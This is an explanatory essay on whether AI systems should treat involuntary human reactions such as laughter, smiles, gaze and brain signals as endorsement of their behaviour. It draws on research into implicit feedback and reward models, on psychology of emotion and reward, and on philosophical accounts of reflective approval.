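# Should AI systems treat involuntary human reactions as endorsement of their behavior?

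## Reactions, approval and the weight each can carry

Many AI systems adjust their behavior to the people who use them, which requires some record of how those people respond. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, record clicks and viewing time. Developers of chat assistants collect ratings of replies. Experimental robots use cameras, microphones and electrodes to detect a smile, a laugh or a change in brain activity. Some of these responses are judgments that a person chose to express, such as a rating or a spoken verdict, and favorable ones amount to deliberate approval. Others are involuntary reactions, which the person did not decide to make. Engineers can train a system on either kind with much the same methods. Whether a reaction should carry the same weight as a judgment is a separate question, partly psychological and partly ethical.

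Suppose someone using an assistant in voice mode mentions a colleague who has just failed a driving test for the fourth time. The assistant makes a cruel joke about the colleague, and the user laughs. An hour later, the user says they would rather it didn't joke like that. The assistant's developers could train it on the laugh, which would produce more such jokes, or on the remark, which would produce fewer. The remark seems like the better guide, since it concerns the joking itself and the user had time to think before making it. But it may also be less candid than the laugh, because the user might have been embarrassed or wanted to seem kinder than they are.

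Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, programmed a small robot to tell jokes, pull faces and make noises for one listener at a time, and to learn from the listener's smiles and laughter alone. A webcam and a microphone monitored the listener, and from each punchline onward, software estimated how likely the person was to be smiling and how likely to be laughing. The robot's reward was the average of the two estimates, and it came to favor whichever kind of act had brought the most reward. In the first of two sessions, the twelve students who met this robot showed more amusement than twelve who met a version that chose its acts at random. All 24 then met the other version and said which they preferred. Just over half picked whichever robot they had met second, although their measured amusement had not changed between sessions.

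An earlier robot comedian responded to more than laughter. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of comedy systems, credits Heather Knight with pioneering staged performances in which a robot tracked the audience after each line and chose its next joke accordingly. Weber and colleagues describe its inputs as including laughter, applause, and green or red cards that spectators held up, so a spectator could laugh and still hold up a red card.

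### How much control a person has over a signal

These signals can be ordered by how easily the person could have withheld them. Brain responses and startle rank lowest. An error-related potential, for instance, is a brain response, measurable at the scalp, that follows the perception of an error whether or not the person wishes to comment. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used such responses, decoded from recordings of twelve people, to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

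Spontaneous expressions such as laughs, smiles and winces allow a little more control. In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025) played jokes to people and told them to keep a straight face. Electrodes over the facial muscles showed that participants could reduce their smiles, though less successfully the funnier they found the joke. While they were trying to hold back, their smiling muscles became active in 14% of trials when the punchline was followed by a video of another person laughing, compared with 8% when the person in the video kept a neutral face. Those who listened alone and suppressed their smiles rated the jokes about as funny as before, so a straight face is weak evidence that someone didn't find a joke funny.

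Captured attention is a step more voluntary. A bright thumbnail can draw a person's eyes before they have decided anything, but they can then look away. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded where people looked and moved the mouse as they read an assistant's answers, sampling both about ten times a second with the participants' consent. Mouse movement is partly deliberate, since readers had to bring the pointer to the text to scroll through a long answer. Habitual scrolling through a feed is also partly voluntary, because a person can stop at any moment but seldom decides on each flick of the thumb.

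A one-tap emoji is plainly an act, but a quick one, and the user may not have thought about whether the system should behave the same way again. A considered verdict, like the one the user gave an hour after the joke, ranks highest. If a person approves of a behavior after considering both the behavior and their own response to it, or would still approve if they did so, their approval is reflective endorsement, which the user in the example withheld.

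The order applies to particular occasions more than to types of behavior. People laugh out of politeness, pose for cameras and press a star rating to close a pop-up window. More control also doesn't always mean more information. A wince is hard to fake, which is largely why it appeals to engineers. *Control Without Control* (2026), on assistive robots, lists wincing among the involuntary cues that researchers have used to inform a robot's actions, along with gaze, heart rate, skin temperature and error-related potentials.

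### What "implicit feedback" covers

In machine learning, signals of preference that a system's builders read from behavior without asking are called implicit feedback. Such feedback can be voluntary, though the term is easy to mistake for a synonym of involuntary reaction. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) sets out the usual division in recommender systems research, in which star ratings, likes and thumbs-up count as explicit, while clicking, watching and buying count as implicit. Buying is voluntary, but it counts as implicit because the buyer's purpose was to get the product, perhaps as a gift, and the system has to infer any opinion of it.

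Research on chat assistants uses the term "implicit feedback" even more broadly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, apply it to what users type, including praise such as "Great job!" Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, apply it to a heart that users of Meta's assistant add by pressing and holding a reply, which the recommender literature would class as explicit feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) instead uses it for the brain's electrical activity, recorded by electroencephalography. The term therefore covers both the reactions people control most and those they control least.

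*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, separates a person's intention from the form of the feedback. A person may intend to evaluate a system, instruct it or describe something to it, or may have no intention toward it at all. Metz and colleagues put facial expressions, gaze and error potentials in this last class. They treat the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback separately. In their formal definition, feedback is explicit when a system can use the measurement directly, like the value of a slider, and implicit when a statistical model must first interpret it. Spoken criticism is therefore implicit even when the speaker chose the words carefully, and Metz and colleagues note that implicit feedback need not be unconscious. A finding that implicit feedback improves a system thus shows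 little about involuntary reactions unless one knows which signal the researchers recorded.

### Wanting, liking and approving

Even when a system reads a signal correctly, the signal may reflect wanting, liking or approving. Suppose someone on a diet walks past a bakery. The smell draws them toward the door, which is wanting. They buy a pastry and enjoy it, which is liking. But throughout, they think they should not be eating it, and they would accept if a friend offered to steer them down another street tomorrow. They do not approve of eating the pastry, because approving means judging that something fits one's goals or one's sense of who one is. The three often occur together, but laboratory work on reward supports separating at least wanting from liking, and most people can think of things they enjoy but do not approve of.

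*Acknowledging human preference types to support value learning*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the distinction to AI and proposes an observable proxy for each state, using facial expressions and body language for liking, behavior for wanting, and stated answers for approving. It then works through a case like the one above, in which Bob, who is dieting and has a sweet tooth, may see sugar and eat it, see it and abstain, or never see it. The post gives each attitude a numerical score and tries several rules for combining the scores. Under some rules, the best outcome is that Bob eats the sugar, but under one that lets his approval decide whenever the scores are moderately bad, the best outcome is that he never sees it. A designer who records all three attitudes therefore still has to choose which one should govern.

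Under this scheme, the laugh at the cruel joke is a sign of liking, a request for another joke would be a sign of wanting, and the remark an hour later is a sign that the user did not approve. On this reading, the laugh and the remark are consistent, because the user found the joke funny but would rather not hear jokes like it. This assumes that the laugh expressed amusement, and Mitschke and colleagues point out that laughter can also accompany embarrassment or derision.

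According to an article from Jagiellonian University, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa holds that a sexist joke makes people laugh only if they accept the outlook it conveys, so their laughter shows agreement and merits blame. His opponents reply that people can find a joke funny without accepting its presuppositions. Even if de Sousa is right and the user's laugh exposes some contempt for the colleague, it could still fall short of reflective endorsement. People discover attitudes in themselves that they would rather not have, and asking for the jokes to stop may be one way to act on such a discovery.

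### How a signal changes a system

An assistant can produce far more replies than people can judge, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the standard procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers called annotators rank possible replies by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The developers combine the rankings where several annotators judged the same reply. They use the results to train the reward model, which can score any reply, including ones no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

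Laughter could replace the rankings with little change to the training process. Software would score the sound of each laugh, the reward model would learn to predict that score from the conversation and the joke, and further training would push the assistant toward jokes with high predicted scores. A user's laugh at a cruel joke would then help shape what the assistant tells people who have never laughed at anything cruel. By contrast, the robot that Weber and colleagues built had no separate reward model and used each listener's laughter only to choose that listener's next joke.

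Turning a reaction into a number involves decisions that the person who reacted never made. Metz and colleagues describe a translation step in which a raw measurement is given a value and a target, which is the piece of behavior the value is about. A slider comes with a scale, and a ranking is of specific replies, but somebody has to decide how bad a grimace is and what it was a reaction to. Weber and colleagues ran into this problem when some listeners took a while to understand a joke and laughed only after the robot had moved on to its next act. In the cruel-joke case, the user may have laughed at the timing, the wording or the colleague's misfortune, and nobody can tell which from the audio. The later remark, however, is explicitly about jokes like that one.

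### Extension, evidence and authority

Developers seldom say why a human judgment should count in training. Coyne distinguishes three roles it might play. When judgments serve as extension, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to settle, and the designers may overrule any answer they think mistaken. As evidence, a judgment gives the designers a reason to believe something about the facts or about what a community thinks and prefers. As authority, a judgment gives the designers a reason to act because of who made it, even if they are not persuaded that it is correct, much as the losing side in a fair vote has reason to go along with the result.

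Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority in this sense just by being an annotator. A group might have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed to be bound by its judgments. He also allows that one judgment can play more than one role, and that evidence and authority combine most easily. His example, borrowed from the philosopher David Estlund, is a jury, whose verdicts bind people partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how their members were chosen.

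Coyne wrote about people who are paid to answer questions, so applying his three roles to involuntary reactions goes beyond his paper. Extension fits them badly, because an annotator can try to answer as the designers would, but an involuntary laugh isn't an attempt to do that. Coyne also puts a good deal of weight on how the question is worded. An annotator asked whether most people would find a reply offensive gives evidence, while one asked whether a system should be able to produce it gives something closer to a ruling. A laugh doesn't answer a question, so nothing in it indicates which role it should play. Users also differ from annotators. If they have any say over how an assistant speaks to them, it is presumably because they are the ones it speaks to, and they wouldn't have to represent the public to have it.

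Existing systems treat reactions in different ways. Chang and colleagues used gaze and mouse movement only as evidence of people's preferences. They asked people which of two answers they preferred, then tested how well the recorded traces predicted the choice. A model that had only the text was right about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and adding the traces raised this to 64%. The joke-telling robot was instead designed to maximize laughter and smiles, and its reward included no stated judgments to check them against.

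Is an involuntary reaction good evidence that a person approves of what a system did? A separate question is whether such a reaction can have authority, meaning that it gives the system or its developers a reason to act without any further inference about what the person thinks. A brain scan that predicted the user's later verdict without error would be excellent evidence, but it would not follow that the scan could replace the user's decision. A tired and hasty "stop that" may be weak evidence of what the user would think after a night's sleep and still be a sufficient reason to stop.

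## What a reaction shows about a person's state of mind

To count the laugh at the cruel joke as evidence of approval, the assistant's developers have to make a series of inferences. A microphone picks up a sound, and software classifies it as a laugh. From that label, the developers infer a feeling, such as amusement, and what the feeling is about. They then infer that the user is in favor of the assistant joking in this way. Any of these inferences can be wrong. The software can mistake a cough for a laugh, and a genuine laugh can express embarrassment, concern something other than the joke, or come from someone who disapproves of it.

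### From the signal to the label

Engineers can check the label fairly easily by having other people listen to the recording and decide whether it contains a laugh. For faces, the usual standard is the Facial Action Coding System, in which trained coders record which muscles have visibly moved, and how strongly, without interpreting the movement as an emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on the face, reports that software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing photos. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. The reviewers expected such software to improve, but even a perfect detector of muscle movements would supply only the label.

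Commercial systems often infer an emotion directly from an image of a face. According to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), emotion-recognition software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa's expression as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The same article describes office doors in Beijing that a Canon subsidiary set up in 2020 to open when someone smiled. These doors only have to detect a smile, so an employee in a bad mood can get in by smiling on purpose. The Mona Lisa scores, however, are about what the sitter felt, and they can't be checked against her own account.

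### From the label to a feeling

Psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues examined what they call the common view, that each emotion has a facial configuration distinctive enough to diagnose it. This depends on both reliability, which is how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion, and specificity, which is how consistently they don't make it when they lack the emotion. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies cited in the review, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. For scowling in anger, Barrett gave a figure of about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. By either figure, angry people mostly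 do something other than scowl, such as cry or even smile.

Most studies did not report how often people scowled when they weren't angry, so it is largely unknown how often a scowl means something other than anger. People also scowl for other reasons, such as when they are concentrating. For anyone trying to read reactions, this gap is a bigger problem than the low reliability, because if people scowled only in anger, a scowl would be conclusive evidence of anger even if most angry people never scowled.

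Smiles can also be a poor guide to how happy someone is. This includes the Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and is reputed to be the sign of genuine happiness. Barrett and colleagues cite two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. Talking to an assistant is also an interaction, so some of people's smiles during it may be social habit.

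Bodily measurements haven't reliably identified emotions. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and patterns of brain activity that distinguish emotions in one study often fail to do so in the next. These findings concern named emotions such as anger and fear, and don't rule out narrower uses, such as detecting from an error-related potential that someone noticed a mistake. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that, with no objective test for an emotion, researchers compare faces with what participants report or what the experimenters expected them to feel. Some mismatches may therefore come from participants who never had the emotion.

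The evidence on culture mostly concerns how people read faces. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in remote, small-scale societies move their faces when they feel something. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently read a wide-eyed, gasping face, the supposed expression of fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. In one task, participants heard a story and picked the face that matched it. They beat chance only when the faces showed feelings that differed in pleasantness. This result is somewhat encouraging for systems that learn from reactions, since many of them may only need to tell pleasant from unpleasant.

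Researchers who defend expression reading think Barrett draws too strong a conclusion. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a reply to an earlier newspaper essay of hers, objecting that she had misdescribed Darwin's claims and undermined the evidence for universality. But Keltner doesn't believe faces and feelings match one to one either, as he wrote in 2017. He thinks each emotion has a typical expression, which people modify when they hide a feeling or follow local rules about what to show. He and his colleagues also argue that there are more than 20 distinct expressions that combine the face with other channels, so studies of six faces may miss a good deal. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Alan Cowen, Keltner and others analyzed six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar settings around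 the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but it links faces to situations, and the researchers didn't ask the people in the videos what they felt.

In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) start from the theory that separate parts of an expression come from separate appraisals, which are quick evaluations of an event, for instance as unexpected or as an obstacle. If they are right, a reaction is closer to a considered judgment than Barrett's account suggests, because it comes from evaluations. But these are quick evaluations of an event, and the user might think differently about the assistant's conduct an hour later.

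According to Northeastern Global News, Barrett's position in November 2026 was that machine learning has not settled the century-old dispute about how to classify emotions, and that context matters. Her article *Context Reconsidered* uses a photograph of a woman's contorted face, which shows Serena Williams in triumph after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tested this with photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Viewers rated the emotions differently when they could read the scenario than when they saw only the face. This objection is weaker against an assistant that can use the whole conversation than against software that scores a cropped face. The assistant's reading of the face still has to be tested against something other than the face.

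### Wanting without liking

A system that correctly infers that a person's state is positive may still mistake wanting for liking. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues separated the two in rats, using an involuntary reaction as their measure of liking. A rat that receives sugar water through a tube in its mouth sticks out its tongue and licks its lips, whereas a bitter liquid makes it gape and shake its head. Because the liquid arrives through the tube, the rat can taste it without wanting it. The researchers measured wanting separately, by how much the rats ate or how hard they worked for food.

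In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy most of the dopamine supply in rats. The rats no longer ate of their own accord, but their facial reactions to tastes remained normal. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the reverse in 1991. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat more without increasing their signs of liking the taste, and if anything they reacted to it with more disgust. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into rats' nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. The rats pressed a lever for sugar more than before when a sugar cue appeared, but their reactions to the taste of sugar did not become more positive.

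These experiments give reason to doubt that people enjoy whatever they pursue. Someone who keeps watching videos may resemble the stimulated rats, and a laugh is probably a better sign of enjoyment than a return visit. Facial reactions don't prove conscious pleasure either, since rats still react to sweet and bitter tastes after surgery disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem. Berridge therefore puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means only the reaction. None of this work measures approval, which requires the ability to judge one's own appetites.

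### What the feeling is about

A reaction's meaning depends on its context, and the reaction may come late, as it did with some of the joke-telling robot's listeners. Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues add that people care about several aspects of a robot's behavior at once (*Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2023). Their robot took portraits of participants, sometimes using humor to get a spontaneous expression. Participants then watched a video of the session and rated each of the robot's actions for skill, social appropriateness and entertainment value. The recorded reactions helped predict the ratings.

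Separate ratings are useful for the cruel joke, which the user might rate as both entertaining and inappropriate. Reducing the laugh to one number would lose that distinction. Expectations also matter. In studies of people training artificial agents, participants gave rewards and punishments according to how well the agent had done compared with what they expected. If smiles work the same way, someone may smile because a robot that usually drops the cup has held on to it.

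### How much a laugh should change the estimate

A weak signal can still be worth having, and its value can be worked out from a few rates. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the assistant tells 100 jokes, and on reflection the user would approve of 40 of them. The user laughs at 60% of the jokes they approve of and at 30% of the rest. That makes 24 laughs at approved jokes and 18 at the others, so the user approves of 24 of the 42 jokes that got a laugh:

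P(approval | laugh) = (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 57%

A laugh therefore raises the probability that the user approves of a joke from 40% to 57%. If the user doesn't laugh, the probability falls to 28%, because the user approves of 16 of the 58 jokes that got no laugh. A developer would do better with this information than without it, but the user would still disapprove of 18 of the 42 jokes that got a laugh.

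The result depends on the ratio between the two laugh rates, here two to one. If the user laughed at 60% of all jokes, approved or not, a laugh would provide no information about approval. The 30% rate of laughing at jokes the user doesn't approve of corresponds to the false-positive rate, which most studies of facial expression leave out. The result also depends on the share of jokes the user approves of. If the user approves of only 10% of cruel jokes and laughs at the same rates, a laugh at a cruel joke raises the probability of approval from 10% to 18%.

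Errors in labeling weaken the evidence further. If software catches 90% of laughs and reports a laugh in 10% of cases without one, the probability drops from 57% to 53%. Collecting more laughs may not help much. Three laughs at similar jokes would raise the probability to 84% if each were independent evidence, but a user who finds cruelty funny and disapproves of it will laugh at the third joke for the same reason as the first. These rates also assume a fixed mix of jokes, but a system that learns to get laughs would change the mix.

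### Signals that people choose

Developers seldom have measured rates like these. A common substitute is to assume that people act more or less rationally and to work backward from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought many kinds of feedback under one formula of this sort. They treat a signal as a choice from a set of options, which nobody need have spelled out, and match each option to a course of action by the robot. The robot is trying to learn a reward function, r, which scores courses of action by how far they fit what the person wants. When each option corresponds to exactly one course of action, the probability that the person picks option c is

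P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is the robot's course of action that goes with option c, and the sum runs over all the available options c′. β represents how rational the person is. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as it rises, they pick the highest-scoring option more often. The more reward a signal implies, the more probable it is. After observing the choice, the robot updates its beliefs about r by Bayes' rule, which also gave the 57% for the laugh.

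The off switch shows why this suits chosen acts. A person who presses it makes the robot stop where it is, when they could have left it alone and let the robot carry on. If stopping scores 2 points higher than carrying on (an invented number) and β is 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person presses the switch. A robot that observes the press should conclude that it was probably about to do something bad, even if the person didn't mean to teach it anything. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shoes lined up by a front door, since somebody must have taken the trouble to arrange them.

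A startled person didn't choose to startle because of what the robot would do next, so there is no choice for the formula to explain. One could still list "laugh" and "no laugh" as options and run the calculation, but the answer would depend on an arbitrary β. Suppose an approved joke scores 1, a disapproved joke scores −1, and silence counts as hearing no joke, which scores 0. A laugh then raises the probability of approval from 40% to 64% if β is 1, and to 93% if β is 3. The user's actual laugh rates in the example justify a rise to only 57%.

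To interpret a reflex, developers need to measure how likely it is with and without approval. They have to record people's reactions, obtain the same people's considered judgments, and count how often each reaction occurs in each case. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this when they paired reactions with the participants' own ratings. Developers can then apply Bayes' rule, which doesn't require the signal to be a choice. People can partly suppress laughter, so a model might need a measured rate for the impulse to laugh and a choice model for letting it out. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formula won't fit every kind of feedback. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

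### Telling a preference from a bias

In the joke example, the likelihood has to be measured against the user's considered approval. Without further assumptions, recording more behavior, including laughs and frowns, cannot replace asking for that approval, because no amount of behavior fits only one account of the user's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

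Even an observer who knew exactly what a user would do in every situation couldn't tell from that alone what the user wants. The user might be perfectly rational and want to do precisely those things, might want nothing at all and behave that way regardless, or might consistently do the opposite of what they want. More observation can't rule out any of these possibilities, because they all predict the same behavior.

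Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and found that the absurd accounts above are among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible account also gives an account about as simple as the original. They argue but do not prove that the sensible account is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it must include details such as why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine.

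Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and must decide whether to call or fold. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with an unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. If Alice wants money and judges by the odds, she calls. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the cards, she also calls. Inspecting her decision process could reveal which explanation is right, but only if the observer already knew what each part of the process represented. The same condition would apply to a brain recording of someone laughing.

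People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, or beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as irrational. A designer has to build some of these into an AI system. One such assumption is that a user's laugh shows what they really like, and another is that the user's remark an hour later corrects the laugh. No amount of extra footage of the user would show which assumption is right.

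In a forum post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers which human signals could help. One is stated regret, as when people say they shouldn't have done something. Another is people's answers to questions about their values, but people sometimes lie or mislead, and labeling the lies means relying on more human answers. He therefore adds emotions and narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and others. He imagines a buyer who offers more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, which most people would call a bias. If the buyer offers more because the seller was complimentary, it looks less like a bias, and if the exchange is being broadcast to the public, Armstrong considers the higher offer perfectly rational. The behavior is the same each time, but in people's narratives, a random number is irrelevant to what they value, while public praise or insult is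 highly relevant.

Armstrong proposes training an AI system to recognize the emotions and narratives that people consider important, and to use them to interpret what people say about their values. The assistant would then use the laugh to help understand the remark, not to overrule it. If the user thinks of themselves as someone who doesn't enjoy a colleague's failures, the assistant would have a reason to treat the laugh as a lapse. Armstrong admits that people's values and narratives are both inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. Another user, proud of having a dark sense of humor, might regard the laugh as honest and the remark as momentary prudishness.

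## Why considered approval is thought to have authority

No recording of the user could show that the remark corrects the laugh, so a developer who builds that assumption into an assistant needs another reason to accept it. Philosophers have offered several, mostly in work on free will and moral responsibility. They start from the observation that people can endorse or reject their own impulses. If the remark expresses such a judgment and the laugh doesn't, the remark may represent the user's own position in a way the laugh cannot. These philosophers were not writing about a machine's obligations to its user, so their arguments need an extra premise before they apply to an assistant.

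### Desires a person would rather not have

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compared people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to move him, but the craving is always stronger. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to move one to act a second-order volition. By forming this volition, the addict sides with abstaining and makes that desire more truly his own. He can therefore claim that he takes the drug against his will, even though he also wants it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same craving but has never cared whether it moves him.

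The user who laughs at the cruel joke may likewise feel an urge to hear another and want not to act on it. If developers treated the laugh as the user's endorsement, it would be like treating an addict's craving as approval of the drug when the addict wants to resist it. But many users never give an assistant's jokes a second thought. They are more like the wanton, because they have no considered judgment that the laugh could contradict.

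Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He can't help wanting the drug, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. By the same reasoning, a person can endorse an involuntary reaction. A user who is proud of their dark sense of humor, for example, may be glad of a laugh they couldn't suppress.

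It is less clear why a desire should have authority just because it is about another desire. Frankfurt concedes that people can form second-order volitions on a whim. One can also ask whether the addict wants to have his second-order volition, whether he wants to have that further desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that a person can stop the series by committing decisively to a desire. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on their work need not ask whether they want to want this.

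Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, found this reply arbitrary. He argued that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so it adds another desire to the conflict without giving any of them special status. The addict could be as indifferent to his second-order volitions as the wanton is to his craving. In the joke example, the wish not to enjoy cruelty might come from passing embarrassment. Frankfurt's account explains how the user can have conflicting desires, but not why this wish should prevail.

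### Valuing something and merely wanting it

Watson himself gives priority to a person's values, whatever the rank of their desires. He imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing worthwhile in doing so. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment," define a good and defensible life. He thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which of their desires should win. This fits the remark, which was about how the assistant should joke and not about the user's desires.

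Watson's account also answers the regress better. People can reject some of their values, but only from the standpoint of others that they keep, and someone who rejected them all would have nothing left to judge by. Values differ from the competing desires because people use them to judge those desires. Watson admits that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts that can't be resolved, and that crediting most people with a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction.

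Watson gives the squash player's urge no weight at all, rather than a small weight that larger considerations outweigh. He draws the same contrast between a celibate man who sees some good in sex but more in abstinence, and a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no reason to act on them. The distinction matters when developers train a model on users' reactions. Suppose they score each laugh at cruel jokes as +1 and each complaint about them as −3 (invented numbers). One laugh and one complaint add up to −2, which might be fair to a user who thinks the jokes are good fun but too unkind. Four laughs would outweigh the complaint, for a total of +1. But if the user is ashamed of having laughed, the laughs should not count in the jokes' favor at all.

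Laughter may still be relevant. Watson points out that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, as when they value a meal for the pleasure of eating it. Comedy seems similar, since a comedy show would fail if the audience approved of the jokes but never laughed. On this view, laughter can count toward a joke's value, but the person's values determine whether it does.

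A verdict put into words isn't necessarily a considered one either. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily color a person's judgment, so that they call something worthwhile only while they want it. A user who says "more like that" while still laughing may be in this state. The later remark came at a cooler moment, but it could reflect the user's upbringing rather than their judgment. Watson gives the example of someone who was raised to think divorce is always wrong and remains averse to it despite seeing no justification for staying married. Similarly, a user raised to think it wicked to laugh at others might feel guilty and ask for the jokes to stop, while judging that a private joke does no harm. In that case, Watson's account would not favor the remark. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly goes further and defends some motives that people don't endorse.

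### Asking whether an impulse is a reason

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the human ability to notice an impulse and step back from it. Someone who feels a strong desire to act can ask whether it gives them a reason to act. The strength of the desire can't settle that question, because they are asking whether to go along with it. Korsgaard also denies that they could settle it by perceiving some value that exists independently of them. She concludes that a desire becomes a reason when the person endorses it on reflection.

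When people reflect on an urge, they judge it by what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a profession. A user who values being a loyal colleague would probably reject the urge to hear more jokes about the driving test. But most people have a jumble of such identities, and an amateur comedian might decide differently.

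Reflection can also weaken disapproval. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose late client left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a newer will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she is tempted to suppress it. She would disapprove of herself for doing so, but she has read David Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts generally do harm. Suppressing the will would stay secret and do good, so her disapproval now seems poorly grounded to her. The user could similarly reason that cruel jokes are bad because they hurt people, and that the colleague will never hear this one. Korsgaard responds that the lawyer has stopped reflecting too soon, because she should also ask whether the act's usefulness is a reason to do it. Considered approval is therefore not always stricter than a first reaction, and the result may depend on how long the person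 keeps reflecting.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard, Nagel (1996) asked why the reflective self has to decide anything when it could simply observe what the rest of the person believes and does. He also asked why it must decide by general reasons, and how it determines what those reasons are. Korsgaard answers the first question by saying that people have to act, and that someone who follows every desire as it arises in effect treats the desire of the moment as a reason. This could apply to a user who asks for another joke, but not to one who laughs involuntarily, because an involuntary laugh isn't an action. A user can notice that they laughed and take no view of it, in which case developers can't treat the laugh as endorsement.

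Even if a user's endorsement settles what counts as a reason for that user, it doesn't automatically give anyone else a reason, including the assistant. To show that it gives the assistant one, we might add the premise that an assistant acts on the user's behalf and should therefore be guided by the user's reasons. This premise is plausible for matters such as the assistant's tone and sense of humor, but less plausible when the assistant's behavior affects other people, since the user's approval can't make it acceptable to mistreat them.

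### Attitudes that answer to reasons

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), distinguishes attitudes by whether they depend on a person's judgment about reasons. A rational person who sees no good reason for a belief will give it up, and the same is true of intentions, admiration and resentment. Hunger is different, because a person may know there is no reason to eat and still be hungry. It therefore makes sense to ask someone to justify a belief, but we can only ask what caused their hunger. A startle is like hunger in this way.

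The user's remark resembles a belief. If the assistant asked for a reason, the user might say that the colleague has been trying hard, which would also count against mocking anyone else who is struggling. Or the user might be afraid of repeating the joke at work, which would not count against jokes about strangers. The user could also withdraw the remark if the reason turned out to be mistaken. Scanlon's distinction shows why the user can be asked for reasons, but not that those reasons are good.

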